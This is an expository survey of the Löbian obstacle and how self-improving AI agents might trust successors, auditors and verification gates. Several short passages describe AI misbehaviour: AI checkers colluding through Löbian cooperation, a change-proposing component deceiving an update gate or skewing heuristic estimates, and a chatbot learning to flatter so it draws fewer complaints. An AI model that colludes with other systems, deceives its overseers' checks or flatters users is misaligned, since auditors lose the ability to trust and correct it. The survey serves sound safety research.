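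An agent usually builds a successor to be better than itself at something, so the agent cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. If it could predict a smarter successor's actions, it would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to rely on general reasoning about how the successor chooses. *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through positions, so they had good reason to expect it to play to win.

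Tests would be a poor basis for approving a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 500 is less than 1%. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a paper with Marcello Herreshoff, that proofs avoid this build-up of risk because everything proved from true axioms is also true. He accepted that the agents in the paper are far from realistic. But he wrote that someone who could not describe perfect chess play even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of writing a practical chess program, and he thought self-modification might be similar.

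### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that the theory proves is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers lets us construct L in any theory with enough arithmetic. The proof also uses the three provability conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one each in steps 2, 3 and 6.

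1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
3. If a conditional and its "if" part are both provable, so is its "then" part. So if L is provable, P is provable. The theory can carry out the reasoning up to this point itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
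4. By assumption, the theory proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining this with step 3, it proves "if L is provable, then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so the theory proves L.
6. Whatever the theory proves, it also proves to be provable. So it proves "L is provable" and, by step 4, it proves P.

Only step 4 uses the assumption. If we replaced "provable" with "true" throughout, step 4 would need no assumption, because "if P is true, then P" is trivial. The argument would then prove any sentence, which is known as Curry's paradox. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot define truth for its own sentences.

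Gödel's second theorem follows from the case where P is "0 = 1". L then means "if this sentence is provable, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "this sentence is not provable", the sentence Gödel used.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it has a proof, in a fixed theory T, that the action is safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) divides such an agent into two parts. One part, which may be very clever and need not be trustworthy, suggests an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. The other part checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof fails. Anyone who believes that T proves only true sentences can be confident that this agent never does worse than the fallback.

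Suppose the agent guards a signing key, and an action is safe if it never leads to the key leaking. The clever part suggests replacing the agent with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, T. From the new version's code, the agent can prove that, apart from a fallback known to be safe, the new version will take only actions that T proves safe. To approve the replacement, the agent must also prove that those actions are in fact safe.

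The agent does not know which actions the new version will choose, so it cannot rely on checking each proof. It needs the general principle that, for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe. This is T's reflection principle, restricted to sentences about safety.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle only if it already proves that every action is safe, including posting the key online. An agent using such a theory would approve anything. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, T does not prove the principle, so the agent rejects the faster version, even though an outsider who trusts ZFC can see that it is as safe as the old one. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the agent doesn't change its code, because tomorrow's copy is also a successor that relies on the same theory.

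The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares also found that the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. This is because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent, and with an inconsistent theory it could prove anything, so it might happen to choose the best possible course of action without a rewrite.

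### A ladder of theories

An agent can avoid this obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each later theory Tn+1 be Tn plus the reflection principle for Tn. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 has the reflection principle for T6 as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if we assume ZFC and the existence of a certain very large infinite set.

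The agent loses a level at each rewrite, so after seven rewrites it is down to ZFC and cannot approve another in this way. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Even an agent that uses a single theory combining T0, T1, T2 and all the rest must choose a particular numbered level for its successor, and that level has only finitely many below it.

Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its predecessor. For example, T1 proves that ZFC is consistent, so an agent that uses T1 can certify that the 1,919-state machine never stops, but its successor, which uses ZFC, cannot.

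### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in successors can be as harmful as too little. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step.

An agent that trusts its own future reasoning can argue that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button gets pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it can wait. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent keeps waiting and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

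An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot conclude that the button will be pressed just because its future self will have a proof, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button now. An agent that starts with T7 and moves down the ladder waits seven times, then presses the button when it reaches ZFC. Any repair that allows endless handovers must therefore avoid justifying endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same problem.

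### Chains without an end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to allow endless handovers. They defined an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory Tn proves the reflection principle for Tn+1, and an agent that uses Tn builds a successor that uses Tn+1. Each Tn consists of Peano arithmetic and a conditional reflection principle: unless n is the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, whatever Tn+1 proves is true.

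For any particular n, Tn can check by calculation that n is not such a code number, and so it obtains the reflection principle for Tn+1. But it cannot prove that no number is such a code number, because that would prove ZFC consistent. If the theories could prove this, they could also prove their own reliability and would be inconsistent. They are consistent, but each proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and so proves a false statement if ZFC is consistent.

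The button example shows that some such defect is unavoidable. Suppose each theory in an endless sequence fully endorses the next, and each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button. The agent that uses Tn can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof, in Tn+1, that a later one will. Since Tn endorses Tn+1, the agent can prove that a later agent will press the button in either case, so it waits. All the others do the same, so no agent presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

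Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a different sequence, which avoids false theories by replacing full reflection with the weaker statement that Tn+1 is consistent, subject to the same condition about n. Consistency is enough to trust a proof that a prohibited event never happens. Suppose Tn+1 proves that the key never gets out, but it does get out at some time t. If the world is computable, Tn+1 can also prove by calculation that the key gets out at time t, which contradicts the first theorem. So if Tn+1 is consistent, its theorem that the key never gets out must be true.

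The same argument fails for the button because no finite calculation can show that nobody ever presses it. Tn+1 could therefore prove that somebody will press it, and still be consistent, even if nobody ever does. The agent cannot rely on a successor's proof that somebody will eventually press the button, so it does not wait. From some point in the sequence onward, the theories are equally strong by a standard measure, so the agents, unlike those on the ladder, do not keep getting worse at mathematics.

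Fallenstein and Soares extended this approach to agents that add up rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less and the total has a known upper limit. A false claim that the total will reach a certain amount can then be refuted after finitely many steps, once the rewards so far plus the maximum possible future rewards fall short of that amount. But the agent must care when it gets its rewards, and the agent in the button example does not.

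Another of Fallenstein's repairs, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory has a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms state that if k is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about k, then the claim is true with k − 1 in place of k.

An agent can then follow the rule of acting only on a proof that the key stays secret for the next k steps. Suppose it considers a successor with the same rule. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. If k is above 0, the successor will have a proof that the key stays secret for k steps after its own action, so by the axiom the key stays secret for k − 1 steps. If the handover takes one step and does not leak the key, the key stays secret for k steps in total, and the agent can approve the successor.

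We can prove from outside that the axioms are true whatever number k stands for, so they never determine its value, but the agent cannot prove this itself. Its theory does not even prove that k is above 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. It is also unclear what it would mean for a real agent to believe in a number that is never specified.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

The obstacle can also stop an agent from using results that it knows to be provable. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. Suppose the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A, and A would justify some action. The machine cannot conclude from the report that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows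 that the proof is valid.

We could program the machine to treat "A is provable" as a licence whenever A is one. This solves the problem with the assistant, but Weaver points out that it doesn't cover every case. For example, the machine may prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. It may also prove that each of the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2), ... is provable without being able to prove that A(n) is true for every n.

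Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, even if that justification is not a formal proof in the theory. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible", and they imply that if each A(n) is assertible, so is "A(n) for every n". Weaver deliberately leaves out "if A is assertible, then A". The logic also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

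The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, including those that use the new predicate. Weaver then adds a rule that if A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". This settles all the cases above without violating Löb's theorem, because the theory never proves that whatever is assertible is true.

The agent's reliability then depends on the soundness of its original theory, which it cannot establish for itself. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence to be assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but adding the assertibility predicate produces a theory that proves "0 = 1 is assertible". That theory then proves every sentence to be assertible, so an agent using it would be licensed to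 take any action.

Delegating action is harder than delegating proofs, because the first agent has to endorse in advance whatever the second one decides to do. Weaver handles this by weakening what each agent must prove before it acts. The first agent needs to prove only that its action makes it assertible that it is assertible that … the goal is achieved, with k1 repetitions of "it is assertible that". The second agent needs k2 repetitions, the third k3, and each number is 1 less than the one before. When the first agent relies on the second agent's proof, it adds one repetition to the second agent's k2, which gives the k1 it needs.

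Ordinary whole numbers cannot go down by 1 forever, so these must be "nonstandard" numbers, which the theory's axioms allow but counting never reaches. Weaver suggests thinking of k1 as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution. The weakened licence also does not prevent endless delay, because an agent may activate a successor if it can prove that the successor will take some licensed action, and activating another successor counts as one.

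### What exactly the theorem limits

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving, for every sentence of some broad kind, that the sentence is true if the agent's theory proves it. This matters when the agent's only reason to think its successor is safe is that the successor will act on proofs in the same theory. An agent can approve a successor for other reasons. For example, if the successor's code sends all output through a filter that removes the signing key, the agent can prove from the code that the output never contains the key, whatever theory the successor uses to choose its actions.

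The agent can also check any particular proof the successor shows it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. A fixed checker can accept or reject each change without first proving that its own theory is reliable. An agent can even endorse part of its own theory without inspecting each proof. For any finite list of the axioms of Peano arithmetic and any sentence P, Peano arithmetic proves "if P follows from these axioms, then P". A successor that uses only those axioms therefore poses no Löbian obstacle, though it can prove less.

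Sometimes an agent can prove that its successors will behave well even when they use its whole theory. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes an infinite series of agents that all use Peano arithmetic. Each can quit (payoff 0), explode (payoff −10), or continue. If agent n continues, it gets 2^−n plus the next agent's payoff. Each agent checks a list of claims in order, such as "continuing pays at least 1", and takes the action in the first claim it can prove.

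Suppose the next agent's list begins with the false claim that exploding yields at least 1. The next agent will not explode, because Peano arithmetic is consistent and does not prove the claim. But the current agent cannot prove this consistency, so it cannot rule out the next agent exploding, and it quits.

If every list instead begins with a claim that would be true if all the agents continued, Löb's theorem helps them all continue. A proof that they all continue would let each agent prove the first claim on its list, and so they would all continue. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that they all continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that they all continue, and they do. The argument fails if a claim about exploding comes before the right claim about continuing.

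An auditor outside the system can use a stronger theory than the agent's. If the agent uses ZFC, an auditor who accepts T1, which contains the reflection principle for ZFC, can prove that every action the agent takes on the basis of a proof is safe. The auditor can also approve the faster version that the agent had to reject, and any number of later versions that follow the same rule. The auditor cannot use T1 to prove that T1 is reliable, but the audit requires only a reason to accept the extra axioms, as with the 1,919-state machine.

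These results concern agents that require proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This alone does not show that such agents can trust their successors.

Another way to avoid the limit is for a machine not to know its own code. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a known result that a truthful machine capable of arithmetic, logic and self-reflection cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly which program it is. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which one. But a machine that rewrites itself has to read the code it is changing, so it can hardly avoid knowing which program it is.

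## Whether a self-improving system needs that kind of trust

The Löbian obstacle does not affect changes that an agent can verify directly. For example, if an agent replaces a slow sorting routine in its code with a faster one, it can prove that both return the same output for every list, without relying on a general claim that its theory is reliable.

### Checking each change with ordinary tools

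One objection to the work on Löb's theorem, from program verification, is that an agent chooses which changes to propose, so it can limit itself to those it knows how to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of its surroundings into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new code might cause, including some that may never happen. This gives a finite-state machine, whose long-run behaviour is decidable. The method rejects many safe changes, but engineers have used similar methods successfully on complex software. The objectors also want to see a realistic system that runs into the obstacle.

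Defenders of the work reply that these methods require the checker to understand the new code. The designers of the first system may understand the second, but not the millionth, which the 999,999th will build on principles that nobody has discovered yet. To trust it, they need a general argument, such as that each version builds only safe successors because its predecessor built only versions that do so. The first system needs the same argument, since it cannot foresee the later designs either. The defenders concede that their examples are toy models. They worry that the rule in these examples rejects one of the most basic safe changes, a faster copy of the same agent. They stress that undecidability does not worry them, since they could accept a rule that rejects some safe changes.

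Which side is right depends on how much of the future an approval must cover. Suppose a fixed checker must approve every change, and the proof for each change has to show only that the new version keeps the checker in place and does nothing unsafe before the next change. An auditor who trusts the checker's theory can then conclude by induction that every version is safe, without knowing the versions' designs. The system itself doesn't have to draw that conclusion. It meets the obstacle only if it must prove, before each change, that everything after the change will be safe too.

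### Proving that a proof will exist

The post *Working through a small tiling result* uses a toy problem to turn this idea into a precise rule. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that starts with it.

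A program counts as good if every such chain accepts the chocolate. The obvious rule is to accept a successor only after proving in a theory T that it is good. If T proves only true sentences, a program that follows this rule is good. But the program cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove in T that every program T proves good really is good, and the Löbian obstacle prevents this.

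The post now defines a program as good if it accepts the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", which Gödel's coding allows. To accept a copy of itself, the program must prove that each successor it accepts is provably good. This is trivial, because the program accepts a successor only if it finds a proof that the successor is good.

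Löb's theorem makes all definitions that fit this description provably equivalent. One reader had objected that programs using different definitions would reject one another, but withdrew the objection for this reason. The new program also accepts the old program and everything the old program accepted.

The drawback is that "good" no longer means that the whole chain accepts the chocolate. To conclude that it does, someone has to infer "good" from "provably good" at every link, which requires trust in T. The program cannot justify this trust, though an outside auditor may have reasons for it.

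As with Weaver's assertibility predicate, the consistency of T alone is not enough. If T is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, T proves that it proves every statement. Then any program that plainly accepts the chocolate counts as provably good, even if it would accept a successor that refuses.

The rule also rejects some successors that are just as safe, such as a program that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. Approving this program would require T to trust its own claims about what it can prove. The author calls the approach brittle and notes that someone had suggested it 13 years earlier.

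The rule also fails for goals that a successor may put off. Suppose a program is good if it presses a button or hands over to a successor that T proves is good. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly if T proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, T does prove that it is good, although no program in the chain ever presses the button. The rule suits requirements that every version must meet immediately, such as never printing the signing key.

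### Proofs of limited length

Real systems can search only for proofs up to some length, which weakens the obstacle. For any particular number m and claim P, T proves "if P has a proof of at most m symbols, then P". This can be proved by checking each of the finitely many strings of at most m symbols. So an agent can in principle approve a successor that uses the same theory but acts only on proofs within that limit.

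One can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most m symbols by checking every string up to that length, but that proof would be exponentially long, and there are shorter ones. According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), the shortest proof is known to be at most some fixed power of m in length, and at least m^ε for some fixed ε above 0. The upper bound relies on the fact that a theory can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. The lower bound is due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák.

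The exact power of m matters for a chain of successors. Suppose certifying proofs of m symbols takes m² symbols. An agent that can handle proofs of a trillion symbols could then certify a successor limited to a million, whose own successor would be limited to a thousand. This would resemble the ladder of theories, except that each successor would lose proof length instead of axioms. If certification took only about m symbols, the limit could stay almost the same from one agent to the next. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) says it is still an open question whether such short proofs exist.

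Proving that a search fails can also take more work than the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that works like the sentence about its own lack of a short proof in ZFC. Such a program might print the key only if it finds no proof of at most k symbols that it will print the key. If the theory is sound, the program prints the key, but every proof that it does so has more than k symbols.

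Approving a successor with a stronger theory might require much longer proofs. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) describes Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the same kind of claim about the theory "T plus the axiom that T is consistent". If so, an agent could use proofs of moderate length to approve successors that share its theory, but not successors with a stronger one.

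Each of these proofs covers only one limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that an agent that needs a single proof for every limit faces Löb's theorem again. Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, such as "an agent with proof limit k never leaks the key". Suppose the theory proves, for all k at once, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)". If f grows fast enough, the theory already proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

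It is enough for the limit on proof length to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of k. Writing the number k takes about log k symbols, so once a theory has proved a general statement, it can prove each instance with only about log k more symbols. The proof of Löb's theorem requires that the theory can prove that it has proved a certain sentence. Critch's version follows the same steps while counting symbols, and the proof of each instance fits within the limit once k is large enough.

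The theorem also depends on how long it takes to verify, inside the theory, that something is a proof. Critch expected this to grow in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. For a specific version of Peano arithmetic, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a fixed power of that length, which is enough for the theorem. The proof language Lean has checked their work. But nobody has calculated a useful value for the threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion can be than the proof of the assumption.

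The same theorem can help two programs cooperate. Suppose each cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will. By Critch's theorem, both cooperate for all large enough k, because the theory can prove that if a short proof of their cooperation exists, they cooperate. Most people expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to be waiting for the other.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that when an auditor uses AI systems to check one another, the systems might use such reasoning to collude. In their simulations, programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about each other's code.

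### Trusting probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities could approve a successor without a proof that nothing will go wrong. Under one proposal, each handover to a successor may carry a small risk as long as the total stays small. If the risk of failure is 0.5% for the first handover, 0.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time, the total risk of an endless chain is at most 1%. But the risk at the twentieth handover can then be no more than about one in 100 million. The agent also needs a reason to trust its probabilities.

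In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences and be almost right about those probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does. This is possible even though no consistent theory can define truth for its own sentences.

To see how this avoids paradox, let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below ½". If the probability of G were below ½, the system would be certain of this, so G would have probability 1. If it were above ½, the system would be certain that G is false, so G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly ½. The system is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits on either side of ½, but is never certain that it equals ½.

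The result shows only that such probabilities exist. Demski and colleagues note that nobody could feasibly compute them. The probabilities also do not prevent endless delay.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. It assigns each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices each day as a slow process lists theorems. Its defining condition, as Levine describes it, is that no trader who runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices.

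This condition leads to a form of self-trust. If the system repeatedly expected its price for a sentence to be higher next month than today, a trader could buy today, sell next month and keep making money. So in the long run, its current probabilities agree with the ones it expects to have in the future.

The condition constrains the system only "in the long run", which is a serious limitation for an auditor who has to judge a particular handover on a particular day. It rules out endless exploitation but allows any finite number of bad prices. As Demski and colleagues point out, the system's early beliefs can be almost anything. The system is also far too slow to use.

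### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent that trusts its later self in this sense has no reason to remove its own safeguards.

Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. The first theorem assumes that the value of a plan depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, some plan without it produces the same behaviour and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance and has no later decisions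 to trust.

In another version, the agent chooses each action when the situation arises, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent like this could gain by modifying itself to press green.

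The theorem for this version therefore assumes that such problems do not arise. It also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present the results as mathematical sketches and hope to replace the assumptions with more realistic ones.

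Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because the agent compares expected values instead of looking for proofs. But the guarantee is different. Under these assumptions, an agent with harmful goals has no reason to change them either. An agent may also make a modification that it sees as neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

### Logics that block Löb's theorem

A more direct approach is to choose rules of reasoning from which Löb's theorem does not follow. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief. These usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows that it knows it. The second assumption plays the same role as the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable. If the agent can also state the kind of self-referential sentence that Löb used, it knows every sentence, including false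 ones.

Ahrenbach keeps the assumption that knowledge is true but drops the assumption that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. An agent may believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. Löb's theorem does not follow from these axioms, because there is a small model in which the axioms hold and the theorem fails.

However, that model does not contain the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach thinks a capable agent must be able to state. If we add them, including the sentence S defined as "the agent does not know S", the logic becomes inconsistent, because it also assumes that the agent knows every theorem.

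1. If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and the agent would not know S. So the agent does not know S.
2. This is what S says, so we have proved S as a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows S, which contradicts step 1.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this paradox in 1960 that does not use the assumption Ahrenbach drops. An agent that keeps the general claim that knowledge is true can avoid the paradox only if it cannot state S or does not know some theorems of its own logic. Ahrenbach mentions, but does not pursue, the option of giving up that claim. The agent would then trust only particular conclusions for which it has reasons, much like an agent that checks each proof it receives.

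### Estimates in place of proofs

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a form of reasoning that works like proof but gives estimates. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the statement's probability. The estimator must always give a guess, which new arguments can change.

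The basic rule is to treat two things as independent until somebody gives a reason to think they are related. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits. Without running the function, we can estimate the chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros by treating the 2^256 outputs as independent random strings. Each is all zeros with probability 2^−256, so the chance that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

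An auditor might use the same kind of reasoning to estimate the chance that some input makes a network print the signing key, or that a modified system will ever do so. A low estimate would be useful even if no proof existed. But it could be badly wrong if the auditor overlooked a connection, such as a trigger that a developer planted in the network. Similarly, the same rule predicts that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime if we overlook that one number in each pair is even.

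Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as producing the same estimate when arguments are repeated or rearranged. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. A system that can choose which arguments to submit for its own modification could therefore distort the estimate without submitting anything false. Before an agent could rely on such estimates to approve successors, someone would have to find a good estimator and then show that it deserves trust.

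### One change or every possible change

*The Self-Improvement Problem* considers a gate, an automated procedure for accepting or rejecting proposed updates to any agent. The paper proves that no gate can always reach a verdict and accept exactly the updates that are real improvements, even when "improvement" is defined very simply.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. Like the programs that defeat Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers, a candidate can run the gate on itself and output 1 exactly when the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a candidate that is no better than the current agent or rejects one that is better.

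The task remains impossible when weakened in either of two ways. A gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time cannot exist, because an ordinary program could go through all the possible coin flips and adopt the more likely verdict. A procedure that only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one cannot exist either, because the list can include a candidate that is an improvement exactly when the procedure does not choose it.

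These results concern all possible modifications taken together, so they do not prevent a system from proving that its new sorting routine is correct, or from proposing only the kinds of changes it can check. They matter more if the part of the system that proposes changes is trying to get the gate to accept a change it should reject. The paper adds that hiding the gate's code makes a deceptive candidate harder to write, but that one could still exist.

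A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the score counts only outputs produced within T steps, and the gate runs each candidate for T steps. A candidate that contains the gate would need more than T steps to run the gate, so it would score 0. The gate can then be correct about every candidate, but only for this time-limited score.

Repeated updates can raise a system's time-limited score while making the system worse. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Its true score is 10 and its time-limited score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task and wrong on another. After five updates, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update met the gate's standard without any attempt at deception. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the decline.

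### From Gödel machines to benchmark scores

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is better, avoids this kind of decline if its theory is sound and its stated goal is the right one. But it must reject some real improvements. In the example with scores of 0 and 1, proving an improvement includes proving that the current agent never outputs 1, and no procedure can confirm this for every agent that never does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* notes that any gate that relies on a fixed proof system therefore misses infinitely many improvements. This limit comes from undecidability and is separate from the machine's inability to prove its own theory consistent.

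More recent systems have kept the name "Gödel machine" but dropped the proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) surveys programs that use language models to rewrite parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code that directs its language model, keeps an archive of versions, and judges them by external benchmarks. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do, so it can keep a version whose own score is modest. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators change along with the agents.

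Löb's theorem does not apply to the way these systems accept changes, because they don't have to prove that a successor is safe and so don't need a reflection principle. Their designers can approve far more changes than a Gödel machine could, including changes to code that nobody fully understands. However, the designers have no guarantee about behaviour that the tests did not cover, and small risks can build up over many changes.

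The conclusions an auditor can draw about a long chain of versions depend on whether the test stays fixed. If every version must pass the same benchmark, and no version can alter it, the auditor knows that the latest version passed, though this may not establish much. If the evaluators change too, confidence in the first evaluator does not justify confidence in later ones. The auditor then needs evidence that each new evaluator is at least as good as the last, which is again a question of trusting a successor.

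An auditor can still prove some properties of a system that improves by testing. For example, if an output filter for the signing key runs on a separate machine that no version of the system can modify, the auditor needs to verify the filter only once.

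## The view that specification and evidence limit audits more than undecidability does

An auditor can verify a filter for the signing key because it is easy to define exactly what the filter must do. Most of what people want from an AI system is much harder to define. Some researchers therefore think audits usually fail before any theorem about computation or proof applies, because nobody has defined the property or because the evidence that the system has it is too weak.

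### Properties without a formula

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to show how hard it can be to write a specification. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a definition would need a detailed world model. Taking aspirin for a headache, for instance, is usually good advice but could be dangerous for a person with a bleeding disorder. The auditor could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would take a reliable way to find out what a network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

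The auditor could check something easier to measure than harm, such as how often users complain. Such a measure may track harm well until a developer trains the system to do well on it. A chatbot trained to avoid complaints might learn to flatter its users instead of giving them better advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

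Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not provide a fixed target. People's values conflict, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and AI systems may change what people value. Judging a system by its results does not solve the problem, because an auditor has to reach a verdict before those results are known. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, people at the time might reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, a verdict based on results would make the same system misaligned in retrospect.

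These arguments count against auditing a system for "alignment" in general, but not against auditing it for something narrower. Großmann accepts that a developer can write down a rule such as "this agent takes only approved actions". An auditor may well be able to show that the agent obeys the rule. But a proof about the agent alone does not show that obeying the rule prevents the harm people care about.

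### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model is necessary because harm depends on the effects of the system's outputs. A verifier might prove from a network's weights alone that a medical system never recommends more than a certain dose, but it would also need a model of the human body to prove that the dose does not harm patients.

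The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and automated searches for bad inputs at level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the auditor knows how much of the system's possible behaviour the search has not yet covered. They rank specifications on a similar scale, with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3. A specification at level 7, the highest, encodes everything that humans might want in every context.

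Errors in the world model threaten this programme more than undecidability does. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier proves that the system stays safe for n steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%, even though the proof is correct.

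People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should cover every item on the list. This keeps the model simple enough to inspect, but as the list grows, fewer useful systems can pass. For example, a self-driving car could hardly drive past pedestrians if it had to be safe whatever they did.

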